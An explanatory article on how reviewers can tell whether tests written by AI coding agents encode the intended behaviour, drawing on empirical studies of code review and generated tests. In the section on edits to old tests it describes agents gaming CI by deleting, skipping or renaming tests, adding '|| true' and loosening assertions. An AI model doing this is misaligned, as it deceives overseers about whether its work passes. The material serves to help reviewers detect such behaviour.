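The long-run effect of a file's position on the software is less certain. Rahman and colleagues tracked the files in 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects and found that the share touched by a later bug fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. This measure is crude, since it marks more than half of all files as buggy, and files at the end of an alphabetical list differ from those at the start in more than the attention they get. The study's clearer result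 is that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so an agent that submits many files at once reduces the reviewer's attention to each of them.

### The test-first experiment

Peter Zembrod, a test engineer at Google, recommended reading tests first in a 2010 blog post, because tests often show what the code is supposed to do. Spadini and colleagues tested this advice in a 2019 experiment with 92 participants, of whom 61% were professional developers and some were students or researchers. About half had more than five years of professional experience, and 62% reviewed code at least weekly.

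Participants reviewed two real changes from the history of JPacman, a small open-source Java project with 42 production classes and 13 test classes. One change added a feature with tests, and the other reorganised production code and added a new test. The researchers planted two kinds of defects in these changes. Bugs, such as copy-and-paste errors or wrong boundary checks, made the code or the test do the wrong thing. Maintainability issues, such as misleading names or documentation, made the code harder to work with but didn't change its behaviour. The first change contained four bugs and two maintainability issues, and the second contained five bugs and three maintainability issues.

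Each participant did one review and could do a second, with the change and the condition chosen at random. The tool opened on the tests in the test-first condition and on the production code in the production-first condition, and participants could switch freely between the two with a button. The production-only condition showed no tests. The tool kept reminding participants to look for both bugs and maintainability issues, and there was no time limit. One researcher judged whether each remark identified a planted defect, and a second, judging independently, agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement).

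| Average share found | Test-first | Production-first | Production only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability issues in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs in test code | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability issues in test code | 18% | 13% | – |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Test-first reviewers found more than twice the share of the bugs in the tests but well under half the share of the maintainability issues in production code. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01) and held up in regressions that accounted for experience, time spent and which change the participant had reviewed. The regression for test bugs gives an odds ratio of about 3.25 (e^1.1792), although the paper's text gives 3.49. Two outside developers who did not know which condition each review came from rated the comments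 about equal in quality.

The paper reports that reviewers found the same proportion of production bugs whichever files they saw first, but the experiment only failed to detect a difference. Test-first reviewers found five percentage points fewer, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect small effects. The text gives a total of 154 reviews, while the table that divides them among the conditions adds up to more than 180. This discrepancy seems unlikely to account for a gap as wide as 40% against 17%.

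The order may have mattered because many reviewers seem to have done most of their work on whichever files the tool opened first. Production-first reviewers took only 58 seconds longer than those who had no tests to read, and test-first reviewers took 1 minute 42 seconds longer, though these differences were not significant. The researchers also could not be sure that everybody pressed the button, and the results were very similar when they analysed only the files that participants saw first. Reading tests first may therefore help mainly by making reviewers more likely to read them.

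### When one author wrote both

Teams would usually accept finding fewer maintainability issues in exchange for finding more errors in tests. A wrong expected value does more harm than a badly named variable, because it hides a bug and then makes the test fail when someone fixes that bug. The researchers also point out that automatic checkers can find some maintainability issues, so teams can recover part of the loss.

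The benefit is less certain when the tests come from the author of the code. For their experiment, Spadini and colleagues chose a project whose domain and requirements the participants would know well, so participants could judge a test against that knowledge and not only against the code. A reviewer of the online shop's change can't tell from general knowledge whether £50 counts. The paper also doesn't describe planting the same mistake in both a test and the production code, which is the case that makes a wrong test pass.

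There is a good argument that test-first review should do better on shared mistakes than the experiment suggests. The £50 test expresses the agent's misreading as a plain example in which a £50 order costs £5 to deliver. Anyone who remembers the owner's request can check that more easily than `total > 50`. The same misreading produced both the test and the code, so a reviewer who catches it in the test has also caught the production bug. In the experiment, however, reviewers who read the tests first found more test bugs but no more production bugs.

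Many people who read tests first do so to learn what the change is meant to do. In the 2019 survey, 18 respondents valued tests as a short overview of the code's behaviour. Six said that their choice depends on how well they know the code, and that they start with the tests when it is unfamiliar. One of the 2018 interviewees infers the behaviour from the tests, then reads the production code and asks questions where the two differ. If an agent wrote both and the tests pass, the two will rarely differ on anything the tests check, because the agent kept working until they agreed. For example, this reviewer would learn from a test that a £50 order is charged for delivery, then find code that charges it, and so see no difference to ask about.

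Reading the production code first has the same flaw in reverse. One survey respondent started with the production files, arguing that it makes no sense to judge whether tests check the right conditions before understanding what the code is supposed to do. But those files show what the code does, and a reviewer who takes that as what it should do will again think the £50 test is right.

Either order can work if the reviewer already has their own expectation of the change. All 12 of the 2018 interviewees said they first read the commit message (the author's note on the change) or other attached documentation. The Eclipse developer then asks himself how he would implement the change before he looks at any code. That habit would expose the mistake in the £50 test if the message contained the owner's words. If the agent also wrote the message, the message may repeat the mistake in the code and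 test by saying that delivery is free "over £50".

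## What must a reviewer check to know that a test encodes the intended behaviour?

A reviewer who has worked out what a change should do can use seven checks to compare each test with that expectation. Only one, tracing where the expected values come from, directly targets tests that pass but encode the wrong behaviour. The other six are still worth doing because a test with the right expected value can fail to check anything.

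| Check | What the reviewer needs |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Find a statement of intent that comes from neither the code nor the agent's summary | The request |
| 2. Trace each expected value to that statement | The request and the tests |
| 3. Confirm that the test runs the real code, not a stand-in | The tests and the production code |
| 4. See whether the test fails when the code is wrong | A way to run the tests |
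| 5. List the cases that the request implies and look for a test of each | The request and the tests |
| 6. Inspect edits to existing tests and CI settings | The changed lines |
| 7. Compare each test's name with its assertion | The tests |

### Finding out what was wanted

The best statement of intent is the request in the requester's own words, such as an issue, a customer's complaint, a specification, or the message that gave the agent its task. The programming tutorial site Real Python recommends working out the goal before reading the code, so that the reviewer judges the code "against intent rather than plausibility".

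The pull request's description is a poor substitute if the agent wrote it, because it then records only the agent's reading of the request. Charoosaei and colleagues advise reviewers to check expected values against the specification or the description, rather than the output of the current code. That works when a person wrote the description, since it records what they set out to do.

Google's book on software engineering describes one part of approval as a check by another engineer that the code "does what the author claims it does". A colleague's claim usually draws on their knowledge of the request, but an agent's claim may contain the same misreading of the request as its code, so the code can pass this check without doing what was requested.

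Asking a second model what the code is meant to do is also risky. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reports that a model asked to judge assertions recognised fewer of the correct ones when the code beside them was buggy. The model rejected one correct-looking assertion because the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the implementation. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but a model that sees only the code still has little besides general knowledge to check it against.

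According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task does not count towards the required number, even though that person may be best placed to check that the tests encode the intended behaviour. Someone else must approve, which gives the change a second reader, but that reader may never have seen the request, especially if it was a chat message. The requester can fix this by pasting the original request into the pull request.

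Finding the statement does not by itself reveal an error. The request may also be out of date or may not cover the case being tested.

### Tracing the expected values

For each assertion, the reviewer takes the test's input, works out from the request what the result should be, and only then looks at the expected value. This takes reading and knowledge of the request, and running the code doesn't help.

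To inject a fault, Charoosaei and colleagues inverted a SciPy function's check for a missing optimizer (a component that searches for the best solution), so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test asserting that the default call raises an error, and the test passed. A reviewer could probably question this test without knowing the mathematics, since people normally expect a function to work with its default settings.

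Reviewers can reasonably start with tests that expect an error. Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the wrong tests in that study expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed a fault. The researchers do not give the share among tests that were merely weak, so these figures do not show how likely an error-expecting test is to be wrong. Reviewers also need to check the other tests, because even when the researchers excluded all error-expecting tests, wrong tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by between 2.6 and 4.3 to one.

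Some tests contain no number to trace. A test might compare the fee with `0 if total > 50 else 5`, which repeats the production code, or compare the output with a saved file that the agent made by running the program. In both cases the reviewer has to choose an input, work out the answer by hand and compare it with the result the test requires.

Tracing takes longer as the number of assertions grows, but it is worth doing on small changes too. Charoosaei and colleagues found the highest shares of wrong tests in smaller pull requests, though some of those shares rest on very few tests. The project's other tests often fail to catch these faults. When the researchers followed each fault through later changes to the project, a test written by the developers eventually failed on it in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

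This check misses untested cases and assertions that are correct but too weak. It also depends on the reviewer reading and calculating correctly.

### Does the test run the real code, and can it fail?

Suppose the shop's checkout page adds the delivery fee to the order total, and an agent tests the page by replacing the fee function with a mock that always returns £0. The test asserts that a £50 order comes to £50, which is correct and which a reviewer can trace to the owner's request. The test passes, but the real function charges £5, so a customer would pay £55.

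Mocks have good uses, such as standing in for a payment service so that a test doesn't make real charges. The reviewer needs to find out which part of the program the mock replaces. If it replaces the part the test is meant to check, the test shows nothing about that part. If it replaces something else, the test is reliable only to the extent that the mock behaves like the real thing.

Agents add mocks often enough for this to matter. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 2,168 repositories for commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 that listed a coding agent as author or co-author. Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest. The gap is smaller when agents and people work on the same project. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median shares were 36% for agents and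 28% for others. In those with 10 to 49, they were 27% and 24%, a difference the researchers call negligible.

The study counted a commit if it introduced a name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". A reviewer can search for the same words. But the count includes sensible mocks as well as harmful ones, so it is a better measure of how often a reviewer must check whether a mock is harmful than of how often one is.

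Instructions to the agent reduce the problem but don't remove it. The browser-use project tells agents never to mock anything in tests except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks, and two of them did not seem to fall under the exception.

A reviewer can check more directly by breaking the production code, for instance by making the fee function return £17, and rerunning the tests. If they still pass, either they never run that code or their assertions are too loose to detect the change. Mutation tools automate this, but a reviewer can make one or two such changes by hand. In the study by Charoosaei and colleagues, 41% to 70% of the generated tests passed on both the faulty code and the correct code, so they did not detect the fault.

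A second way is to run the new tests on the old version of the code. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, a 2026 guide by Andrea Griffiths, says reviewers should approve a change to non-trivial logic only if it includes a new test that fails on the old behaviour. In her view, an agent that can't produce such a test for a bug fix has either repaired the bug only partly or misunderstood it.

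The reviewer should also read the failure message. If the new test calls a function that did not exist before, it will fail on the old code whatever it asserts. The failure is useful when the old code ran and gave the old answer.

A test that fails on the old code can still expect the wrong value. Charoosaei and colleagues ran their wrong tests on the code as it stood before each pull request. Only 0.2% of the tests they could compare passed there, so almost all of these would have met GitHub's condition. This is not very surprising, because the model had written each test to cover lines that the pull request changed. A failure on the old code shows that a test responds to the change, which a wrong test can also do.

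### The cases that nobody tested

The reviewer next lists the situations the request implies, with the expected result for each, and looks for matching tests. Redgate's *The Zen of Code Reviews* recommends thinking in equivalence classes, groups of inputs the program should treat alike. A good set of tests has at least one example from each group and examples at the edges between groups.

The main advantage of starting from the request is that the reviewer can notice something the agent forgot to build. Coverage measures only the code that exists, so it could still be 100% if the owner had also asked for free delivery for anyone with a membership card and the agent had overlooked that sentence.

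Model-written tests can also miss the fault they are meant to catch. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of how language models go wrong when they repair programs, describes tests that never reach the faulty code, tests whose assertions are too weak, and tests that exercise only part of what the bug affected, as well as tests that expect the wrong output or wrongly expect an error. One generated test checked only comparisons with null (a marker for "no value"), which the buggy program already handled correctly. Running that test on the old code would expose the problem, because the test would pass. But a test that covers only part of the affected behaviour can fail on the old code, as it should, and still leave the rest untested, so the reviewer also needs the list of behaviours to be tested.

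Existing tests may not fill the gap. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) measured test coverage in 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines the agents changed in Java and 27.0% in Python. In about two-thirds of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines. Where agents included their own tests, these raised coverage in 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones.

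A reviewer's list of cases needs to include the expected result as well as the input. If the list says only "exactly £50", the reviewer will tick off a test for an order of exactly £50 even if the test expects the wrong result. A reviewer who wrote "exactly £50, free" will see the mistake, but only if they also trace the test's expected value.

### Edits to old tests, and the names of new ones

Existing tests are often the only part of a change that the agent did not write, so the reviewer should look closely at any that the agent edited. Griffiths warns that agents which fail CI have an obvious way to pass it: remove the tests, skip a step, or add `|| true` to a test command, which makes the command count as successful even when it fails. She asks reviewers to look for four things:

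- a lower coverage threshold
- tests that the agent removed, renamed or marked as skipped
- automatic checks that no longer run on pull requests or on forks (other people's copies of the project)
- steps in CI that now run only under new conditions

If a reviewer finds any of these, GitHub's guide requires an explicit justification before the review goes on.

Renaming belongs on that list because some testing tools find tests by name. Pytest, a common Python testing tool, looks for files whose names start with `test_` or end with `_test`. If an agent renames `test_fees.py` to `fee_checks.py`, pytest can stop running its tests without reporting a failure. Reviewers should also look for loosened assertions, such as one that used to require a fee of £5 and now accepts any fee that isn't negative. That change doesn't affect the number of tests or the coverage.

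Agents may not delete or modify tests more often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories. Those with agent involvement deleted tests less often than human-written ones of the same size (odds ratios of 0.51 to 0.77) and modified them less often (0.70 to 0.76). When they modified tests, they were more likely to add assertions. Because the study covered only merged pull requests, its figures would leave out any that reviewers rejected for deleting tests. The results also varied a lot between repositories.

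When a requirement changes, tests of the old requirement should change too, so fewer test edits are not always better. A reviewer who inspects only the edits will miss any test that the agent should have updated but left alone.

Comparing a test's name with its assertion is the quickest of the seven checks, and a reviewer can do it without reading the request or running any code. If a test called `test_delivery_free_at_50` asserts a fee of £5, one of the two is wrong. An agent could produce this mismatch by taking the name from the request and the number from the code. The check doesn't show which one is wrong, and it finds nothing when the agent took both from the same misreading. It also doesn't work on names such as `test_fee_2`, which don't state the expected behaviour.

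### The seven checks on the delivery fee

In the delivery-fee example, the agent wrote `total > 50` where the request needed `total >= 50`, and all three of its tests pass. Suppose the test names match their assertions and the agent changed no other test.

| Check | What the reviewer finds | Does it expose the mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement of intent | The owner's sentence: "£50 or more" | Not yet |
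| Expected values | £60 should be free and £40 should cost £5, as the tests demand. £50 should be free, but the test demands £5 | Yes |
| Real code | All three tests call the agent's function, with no mocks | No |
| Breaking the code | If the function always returns £0, the £40 and £50 tests fail. If it always returns £5, the £60 test fails | No |
| Running on the old code | The £60 test fails, and the £40 and £50 tests pass | No |
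| Missing cases | There is a test below £50, one at £50 and one above | No |
| Edits to old tests and CI | None | No |
| Names | Each name agrees with its assertion | No |

A reviewer who skips the owner's sentence and checks the £50 test against the code will only grow more confident in the wrong answer.

Running the tests on the old code is no better, because the £50 test passes there too. The £60 test fails, and that one failure meets GitHub's condition for the whole pull request.

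The run does give a hint, though. The two tests that pass on the old code are the ones where the agent took the fee to be unchanged. A reviewer can then ask whether the fee on a £50 order was supposed to change, but must look for the answer in the owner's sentence because the output doesn't contain it.

If the shop had already had a test checking that a £50 order is charged £5, the right change would have broken it, and the agent would have had to edit it. With the wrong change, that test would still pass and would not appear among the changed files the reviewer sees. The older test, probably written by a person, would also seem to confirm the agent's.

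### What Google and GitHub tell reviewers

The most relevant page of eng-practices, Google's public guide to code review, is *What to look for in a code review*. It has a short section on tests and others on functionality, naming and context. The table compares this page with Griffiths's guide for GitHub.

| Check | eng-practices | GitHub's agent guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement of intent | Partly: does the change do what the developer intended? | Partly: the reviewer should know the context and be able to state the purpose in a sentence |
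| Expected values | Only as a general duty to make sure that tests are "correct" | Omitted |
| Real code | Omitted | Omitted |
| Can the test fail? | Included, without a method | Included: a test must fail on the old behaviour |
| Missing cases | Partly: think about edge cases in the production code | Partly: check boundaries in the production code |
| Edits to old tests and CI | Partly: don't accept a change that leaves the system less tested | Included in detail |
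| Names | Partly: advice on names in general | Omitted |

eng-practices makes the principle clear: "a human must ensure that tests are valid". It then asks whether the tests will fail when the code is broken and whether each assertion is simple and useful. A reviewer could answer yes to both for the £50 test. The section also asks whether tests will start to give false alarms if the code changes. The £50 test will do so as soon as somebody corrects the `>`, but a reviewer has to know that the code needs correcting to see this.

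Google wrote the guide for changes made by people. It tells reviewers to ask what the developer intended, then whether that is good for users. With an agent's change, "the developer" could be the agent or the person who made the request, and it matters which. The guide also lets reviewers scan over some generated code, but not code that a human wrote. "Generated" presumably refers to files that a tool produces mechanically, but someone reading it literally today could skim an agent's tests. Google has probably stopped updating the guide. According to the blog gu-log (2026), GitHub lists the repository as archived since 21 November 2025, so nobody can edit it there.

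Griffiths, whose guide is about agents throughout, warns reviewers about code that "compiles, passes every test, and is wrong". She recommends following one critical path through the production code from input to output and checking boundary conditions such as zero, the maximum and empty input. A reviewer who did this for the shop with an order of £50 would get a fee of £5, and would catch the mistake without reading the test if they remembered the owner's words. But she does not tell reviewers to find those words first, and her examples do not include the boundary that matters here.

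She also suggests a timetable of about ten minutes, in which reviewers spend one minute on CI and test settings, two on new helper functions, three on the critical path, and a final minute asking for a test that fails on the old behaviour. It includes no time for reading expected values. Tracing those values would add a minute or two for a change with three tests, but for one with 60 tests it could take longer than the rest of the review.

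Other published advice partly fills the gap. GitHub's documentation on AI-generated code tells reviewers to check the output against their requirements and to watch for tests that the tool deleted or skipped instead of fixing. It also suggests asking the model which functional tests are missing. JetBrains' *Code Review* concentrates on whether tests exist and whether they cover the complicated parts of the code, and the agent's tests meet both conditions. Redgate's checklist comes closest to tracing expected values. Its first item is to compare the requirements with the unit tests, and its second is to compare the tests with the main code. A reviewer who followed that order would read the owner's sentence before the agent's `>`.

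### When the request does not settle the answer

Suppose a customer uses a £10 voucher on £55 of goods, and the owner asked for free delivery on orders of £50 or more. Delivery is free if the £50 minimum applies before the voucher, and costs £5 if it applies after. The agent had to choose one reading when it decided what `total` means, perhaps without noticing the choice. A test for this order can pass whichever reading the agent built.

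Here the reviewer can do all seven checks properly and still not know whether the test is right. Running the code will show which interpretation the agent chose, but only the owner can say which one the shop wants.

Clearer requests reduce the number of such cases. GitHub's *Speed is nothing without control* recommends giving an agent a goal and explicit constraints. One of its model requests is for a function that formats currency, handles dollars and euros, and rounds up to two decimal places. But "rounds up" could mean always rounding upwards, which turns 10.001 into 10.01, or, used loosely, ordinary rounding, which turns it into 10.00. The request gives some support to a test that expects either value.

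Reviewers can check whether the request settles the intended behaviour by working out the expected result from it before they look at the code or the test. If they can't, or if they can think of two results that a sensible person might defend, the request hasn't settled it. GitHub's documentation suggests asking the model what "assumptions about business logic, design preferences, or user behaviors" the code makes. The answer may raise useful questions, but it won't include assumptions that the model has failed to recognise.

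The reviewer should ask the owner about a concrete case, such as "If someone buys £55 of goods with a £10 voucher, is delivery free?" The owner can answer yes or no without knowing the code. The reviewer should then add the answer to the issue, so that the next reader can trace the expected value without asking again.

Sometimes the reviewer already knows the intended behaviour. Griffiths points out that an agent lacks the team's knowledge of past incidents and edge cases, much of which nobody has written down. A reviewer who remembers that the shop's last promotion ignored vouchers has good evidence that this one should too. But if the reviewer is only guessing what the owner would want, and one reading is more natural than the other, the agent is likely to have made the same guess, so their agreement doesn't show that the test is right.

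If nobody is available to answer, the worst choice is to accept a precise test of the unsettled case. Charoosaei and colleagues warn that such a test makes faulty behaviour "look specified", and a later developer may assume the owner chose the £5. The reviewer can ask the agent to remove the test or label it as a record of what the code does now. The agent could also write an assertion that accepts either £0 or £5, which would pass whichever fee the owner chooses and still catch a fee of £17.

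## Could people spot wrong expected values in generated tests before language models?

Programmers had tools that wrote tests long before they had language models. EvoSuite (for Java) and IntelliTest (for C#) choose inputs that run as much of the code as possible and record the results as expected values. Given the shop's code, such a tool might try an order of £50, get a fee of £5 and write a test that expects £5. That test passes, and a person has to decide whether £5 is correct. A 2026 experiment tested the same skill on model-written assertions.

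In *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (2017), Honfi and Micskei asked 54 master's students to mark tests from IntelliTest as right or wrong. Pastore and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge assertions from EvoSuite and correct the wrong ones. In *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (2015), Fraser, Staats and colleagues gave 97 people, nearly all students, an hour to test a class with or without EvoSuite. The second of their two experiments replicated the first, which they had published as *Does automated white-box test generation really help software testers?* (2013).

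Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, used invariants instead of tests. An invariant is a statement that should hold every time the code runs. They used a tool called Daikon, which runs code on many inputs and proposes statements that were true each time. For a stack (a pile of items where a program adds and removes only at the top), it proposed that reading the top item returns `null` exactly when the stack is empty.

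| | Participants | Material | Task | Judged against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staats and colleagues | 30 students | 3 Java classes, with 84 to 127 invariants each | Mark each invariant correct or incorrect | The code itself |
| Pastore and colleagues | Online workers, with or without a qualifying test | 25 tests with 57 assertions | Judge each assertion and correct the wrong ones | Documentation |
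| Fraser and colleagues | 97, nearly all students | 4 Java classes with 5 planted faults each | Build a good set of tests in an hour | Documentation |
| Honfi and Micskei | 54 master's students | 15 tests for a class in one of two C# projects | Mark each test right or wrong | Comments in the code |

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who judges a recorded value can accept a wrong one or reject a right one. Accepting the £50 test lets the shop's bug through. Rejecting the £40 test, which correctly expects a £5 fee, wastes time, and it introduces a bug if somebody then changes the code to match the objection.

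Each mistake has its own rate:

a = wrong values accepted / all wrong values

r = right values rejected / all right values

If w is the share of values that are wrong, overall accuracy combines the two:

accuracy = 1 − w·a − (1 − w)·r

When few values are wrong, w is small and a barely affects the result. Staats and colleagues asked undergraduates to judge 84 invariants for a class representing polynomial functions, and 83.3% of the invariants were correct. On average, the students accepted 45% of the wrong invariants and rejected 32% of the right ones, for an accuracy of about 66%. A student who marked every invariant correct without reading any would have scored higher, at 83%, but caught no errors.

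The table gives the two rates for the three experiments in which people judged each item separately. The rows for Staats and colleagues show the range of averages across the three classes.

| Who judged what | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honfi and Micskei: students, Bitcoin library | 23% | 20% |
| Honfi and Micskei: students, mathematics library | 40% | 23% |
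| Pastore and colleagues: qualified workers, simple cases | 13% | 8% |
| Pastore and colleagues: qualified workers, hard cases | 22% | 38% |
| Staats and colleagues: graduate students | 26–54% | 9–29% |
| Staats and colleagues: undergraduates | 40–59% | 26–32% |

In every experiment, people on average accepted correct values more often than incorrect ones, but sometimes not by much. The undergraduates who judged the stack class accepted 74% of its correct invariants and 59% of its incorrect ones. In an earlier study that called sorting Daikon's invariants "relatively easy", participants had a tool that checked the invariants for them.

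Only two of the 54 students in Honfi and Micskei's experiment judged all 15 tests correctly. More than half of those who worked on the Bitcoin library caught every wrong test, and the 23% average comes from the rest. The rates for Pastore and colleagues are approximate because their published counts don't quite match their material. In the simple cases, 20 workers judged each of 23 wrong assertions, which should give 460 judgements, but the counts add up to 428.

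The rate of wrongly rejected tests matters more when wrong tests are rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 tests are wrong, within the 8% to 17% range that Charoosaei and colleagues found for model-written tests. A reviewer with the average rates from the mathematics library would catch 6 of the 10 wrong tests and object to about 21 of the 90 right ones. Roughly three out of four objections would be mistaken, and the author might eventually stop taking them seriously.

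### What testers did with the wrong tests

Fraser and colleagues set a task closer to ordinary work, in which participants had to improve a set of tests and not just grade it. They told participants that a test that reveals a fault should fail. EvoSuite's assertions recorded what the faulty code did, so participants using it had to find and correct the assertions that captured faulty behaviour. The researchers then ran each participant's final tests on the correct version of the class, where any test that failed expected incorrect behaviour.

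The classes represented a command-line option, a fraction, the document-type line at the top of an XML file, and a list of whole numbers. The list appeared only in the replication.

| Average number of wrong tests left at the end | EvoSuite, first experiment | By hand, first experiment | EvoSuite, replication | By hand, replication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option | 8.5 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 1.6 |
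| Fraction | 5.1 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| Document type | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| List | – | – | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The researchers had expected the number of wrong tests to fall as people worked through them. In the first experiment, it stayed about the same for the whole hour. In the replication, some participants reduced it, but most finished with about as many as they started with.

Only the option class showed a statistically significant gap between EvoSuite and hand-written tests in both the original study and the replication. For the fraction class, the gap reversed in the replication, where people who wrote their own tests had 9.5 wrong ones out of about 23. The researchers could not explain the reversal, but it shows that people who write tests by hand also get many expected values wrong, at least when the code they are testing is faulty.

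In the first experiment, Fraser and colleagues also calculated how many of the five faults EvoSuite's tests would have exposed if participants had corrected every wrong assertion. The averages were 3.0 for the option class, 2.9 for the fraction and 2.6 for the document type. Participants who used EvoSuite found an average of 0.4, 2.3 and 1.0, and they may have found some of those faults with tests they wrote themselves rather than by correcting assertions. Fraser and colleagues found no significant difference in either experiment between the number of faults found by EvoSuite users and by people working by hand, although EvoSuite's tests usually covered far more of the code.

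These figures don't distinguish wrong tests that somebody read and accepted from wrong tests that nobody reached. The option class probably had many that nobody reached. On the fraction class, EvoSuite users spent roughly three minutes on each generated test before they began testing in earnest. The final test suites for the option class in the first experiment held about 47 tests, which would take more than two hours at that pace, and participants had one hour.

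In the first experiment, the researchers had set up EvoSuite wrongly for the document-type class, so it could not load another class that the code needed. EvoSuite recorded the resulting missing-class error as the expected behaviour in many of its tests. These tests failed when participants ran them, because the development environment was set up properly. Participants deleted five to ten tests in the first ten minutes, but they were mostly unwilling to throw out the whole set, and none noted the problem.

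### What participants could check against

A reviewer of the £50 test can look up the owner's sentence. The participants in these experiments had less to go on, and the students who judged invariants had no separate statement of what the program was meant to do. Staats and colleagues told them to assume that the program was correct, because the invariants were meant for regression testing, and "the program should do what it already does". An invariant counted as incorrect if some input could break it. The experiment therefore measured how well people reason about code, not whether they would notice code that consistently does the wrong thing.

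Its error rates are still useful because participants accepted between a quarter and well over half of the incorrect invariants, even though they had no vague request to interpret. They made these mistakes partly because an invariant is a claim about every input, which is harder to check than one expected value. For example, the invariant about the empty stack looks right until you consider putting `null` on the stack and reading it back. Among the invariants that more than 80% of participants misjudged, the researchers found several like this, where the participant's idea of how the program should behave matched the tool's conclusion but a rare case contradicted both.

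Pastore and colleagues gave workers the test and the documentation of each method it called, but not the code of the class being tested. This is the cleanest version of the task because the faulty code can't mislead workers who don't see it. For the simple cases, the researchers planted faults in Java's own `Stack` class. One of these tests created a new stack and asserted that it was not empty. The hard cases were four tests of classes with complicated interfaces and real bugs from public bug reports.

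Poor documentation seems to have hurt workers' accuracy most when the assertion was right. Workers passed 90% of the right assertions in the simple cases and 46% in the hard ones. One hard test created a table with an initial capacity of 174 and asserted that its capacity was 3. The assertion was correct because the library uses that value only as a starting point for its own calculation, but the documentation was unclear and workers expected 174.

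The comparison does not isolate the effect of documentation, though. Most Java programmers know what a stack does without reading about it, and a worker could have run the test on a real copy of `Stack` to get the right answer. The hard cases also had only seven assertions.

Honfi and Micskei's students saw the comment for each method beside the test, and they also had the whole project open and could run it. Most of them did run the tests, though a pass couldn't settle the question. The tests that caused the most trouble were ones where the comment left something out:

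- A correct test expected an error that the method's comment didn't mention, though the documentation of another method it called implied it. More than half the students rejected the test.
- A correct test asked for a calculation involving the factorial of 171, which is too large for the program to store. According to the documentation, such numbers "overflow", and the code returned infinity. Students probably expected an error instead.
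- A wrong test covered the number of ways to choose some items from a larger set, where the researchers had removed or altered a check on the inputs. The comment didn't mention the check, though anyone who worked from the mathematical definition could have seen that the answer was wrong.

In the first two cases the gap led people to reject a correct value, and in the third it led them to accept a wrong one. Clearer comments would probably have prevented some of these mistakes, but none of the four sets of experiments compared two groups that had the same tests with better or worse documentation.

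### More time, more people, more experience

The undergraduates in Staats and colleagues' experiment had 35 minutes for 84 to 88 invariants, or about 25 seconds each, so some of their errors must have come from haste. Honfi and Micskei's students averaged about two minutes per test but still accepted a quarter to two-fifths of the wrong tests. They got faster as they went, partly because each method had three tests and the third needed less reading, but a few spent only seconds on the last tests. At two minutes each, reviewing an agent's 60 tests would take two hours.

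Pastore and colleagues also tested whether asking more people helped, accepting an option for an assertion if at least 60% of a group of workers chose it. With five workers, the vote on the simple cases was right 93% of the time and wrong 4% of the time, with the rest undecided. On the hard cases, the vote was wrong 33% of the time with five workers and 29% with 20. Even with 20 workers and a 90% threshold, the vote was wrong on one of the seven assertions, so at least 18 workers had made the same mistake. A second or third reviewer will catch a careless slip by the first, but reviewers who all work from the same unclear documentation may agree on the wrong answer.

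Noticing a wrong value was harder than replacing it. When workers marked an assertion as wrong and proposed a new one, the replacement was right 87% of the time in the simple cases and 95% in the hard ones, though the second figure comes from only 20 replacements.

Results depended heavily on which workers were asked. Workers who had passed no qualifying test picked the right option 38% of the time on four of the simple cases and recognised only 20% of the wrong assertions. The qualified workers, who got 90% right on the full set of simple cases, had first passed a short test that asked them to judge two assertions and an expected error. In effect, the researchers selected for the skill they wanted to study. The median wait for answers from qualified workers was 4 days for five answers and 26 days for fifteen, and each answer cost 15 to 20 cents.

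General experience predicted performance much less well. Staats and colleagues found no correlation above 0.3 between students' performance and their grades, years of programming or confidence. Honfi and Micskei also found no significant effect of programming experience. Students with one to two years of work experience wrongly rejected 27% of the correct tests, against 16% for those with under six months (p = 0.009), but the researchers picked out those two groups after finding a difference somewhere among five, so the result needs to be replicated. Honfi and Micskei later reported on 106 participants in *Classifying generated white-box tests* (2019) and again concluded that the task isn't trivial.

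### Students, small classes and planted faults

Most of the participants were students, and some may have misread the test code itself. Before their experiments, Fraser and colleagues asked participants whether each of five assertions would come out true or false, and on average 79% of the answers were right. Professionals who read tests every week would presumably do better on that quiz and might make fewer errors from misreading tests. There were too few professionals to check this, since only five of the 97 participants worked in industry and only one of those was a Java programmer. Over half of Honfi and Micskei's students had at least six months of industrial work experience, which makes them closer to junior developers.

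Staats and colleagues gave participants unfamiliar classes of 35 to 150 statements, after removing methods that needed much linear algebra or calculus. Real changes are often larger and depend on more of the surrounding system, which should make wrong values harder to spot. But a reviewer who has worked on a project for years may remember what the code is for, an advantage no participant had.

The location of a fault may also affect whether people spot a wrong test. Honfi and Micskei planted the Bitcoin library's faults in the class under test and the mathematics library's faults in other classes that it relied on. Students accepted 40% of the wrong tests for the mathematics library and 23% for the Bitcoin library (p = 0.045), though the two libraries also differ in other ways. The faults in these studies were artificial, except in Pastore and colleagues' four hard cases, which came from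 bugs that developers had made.

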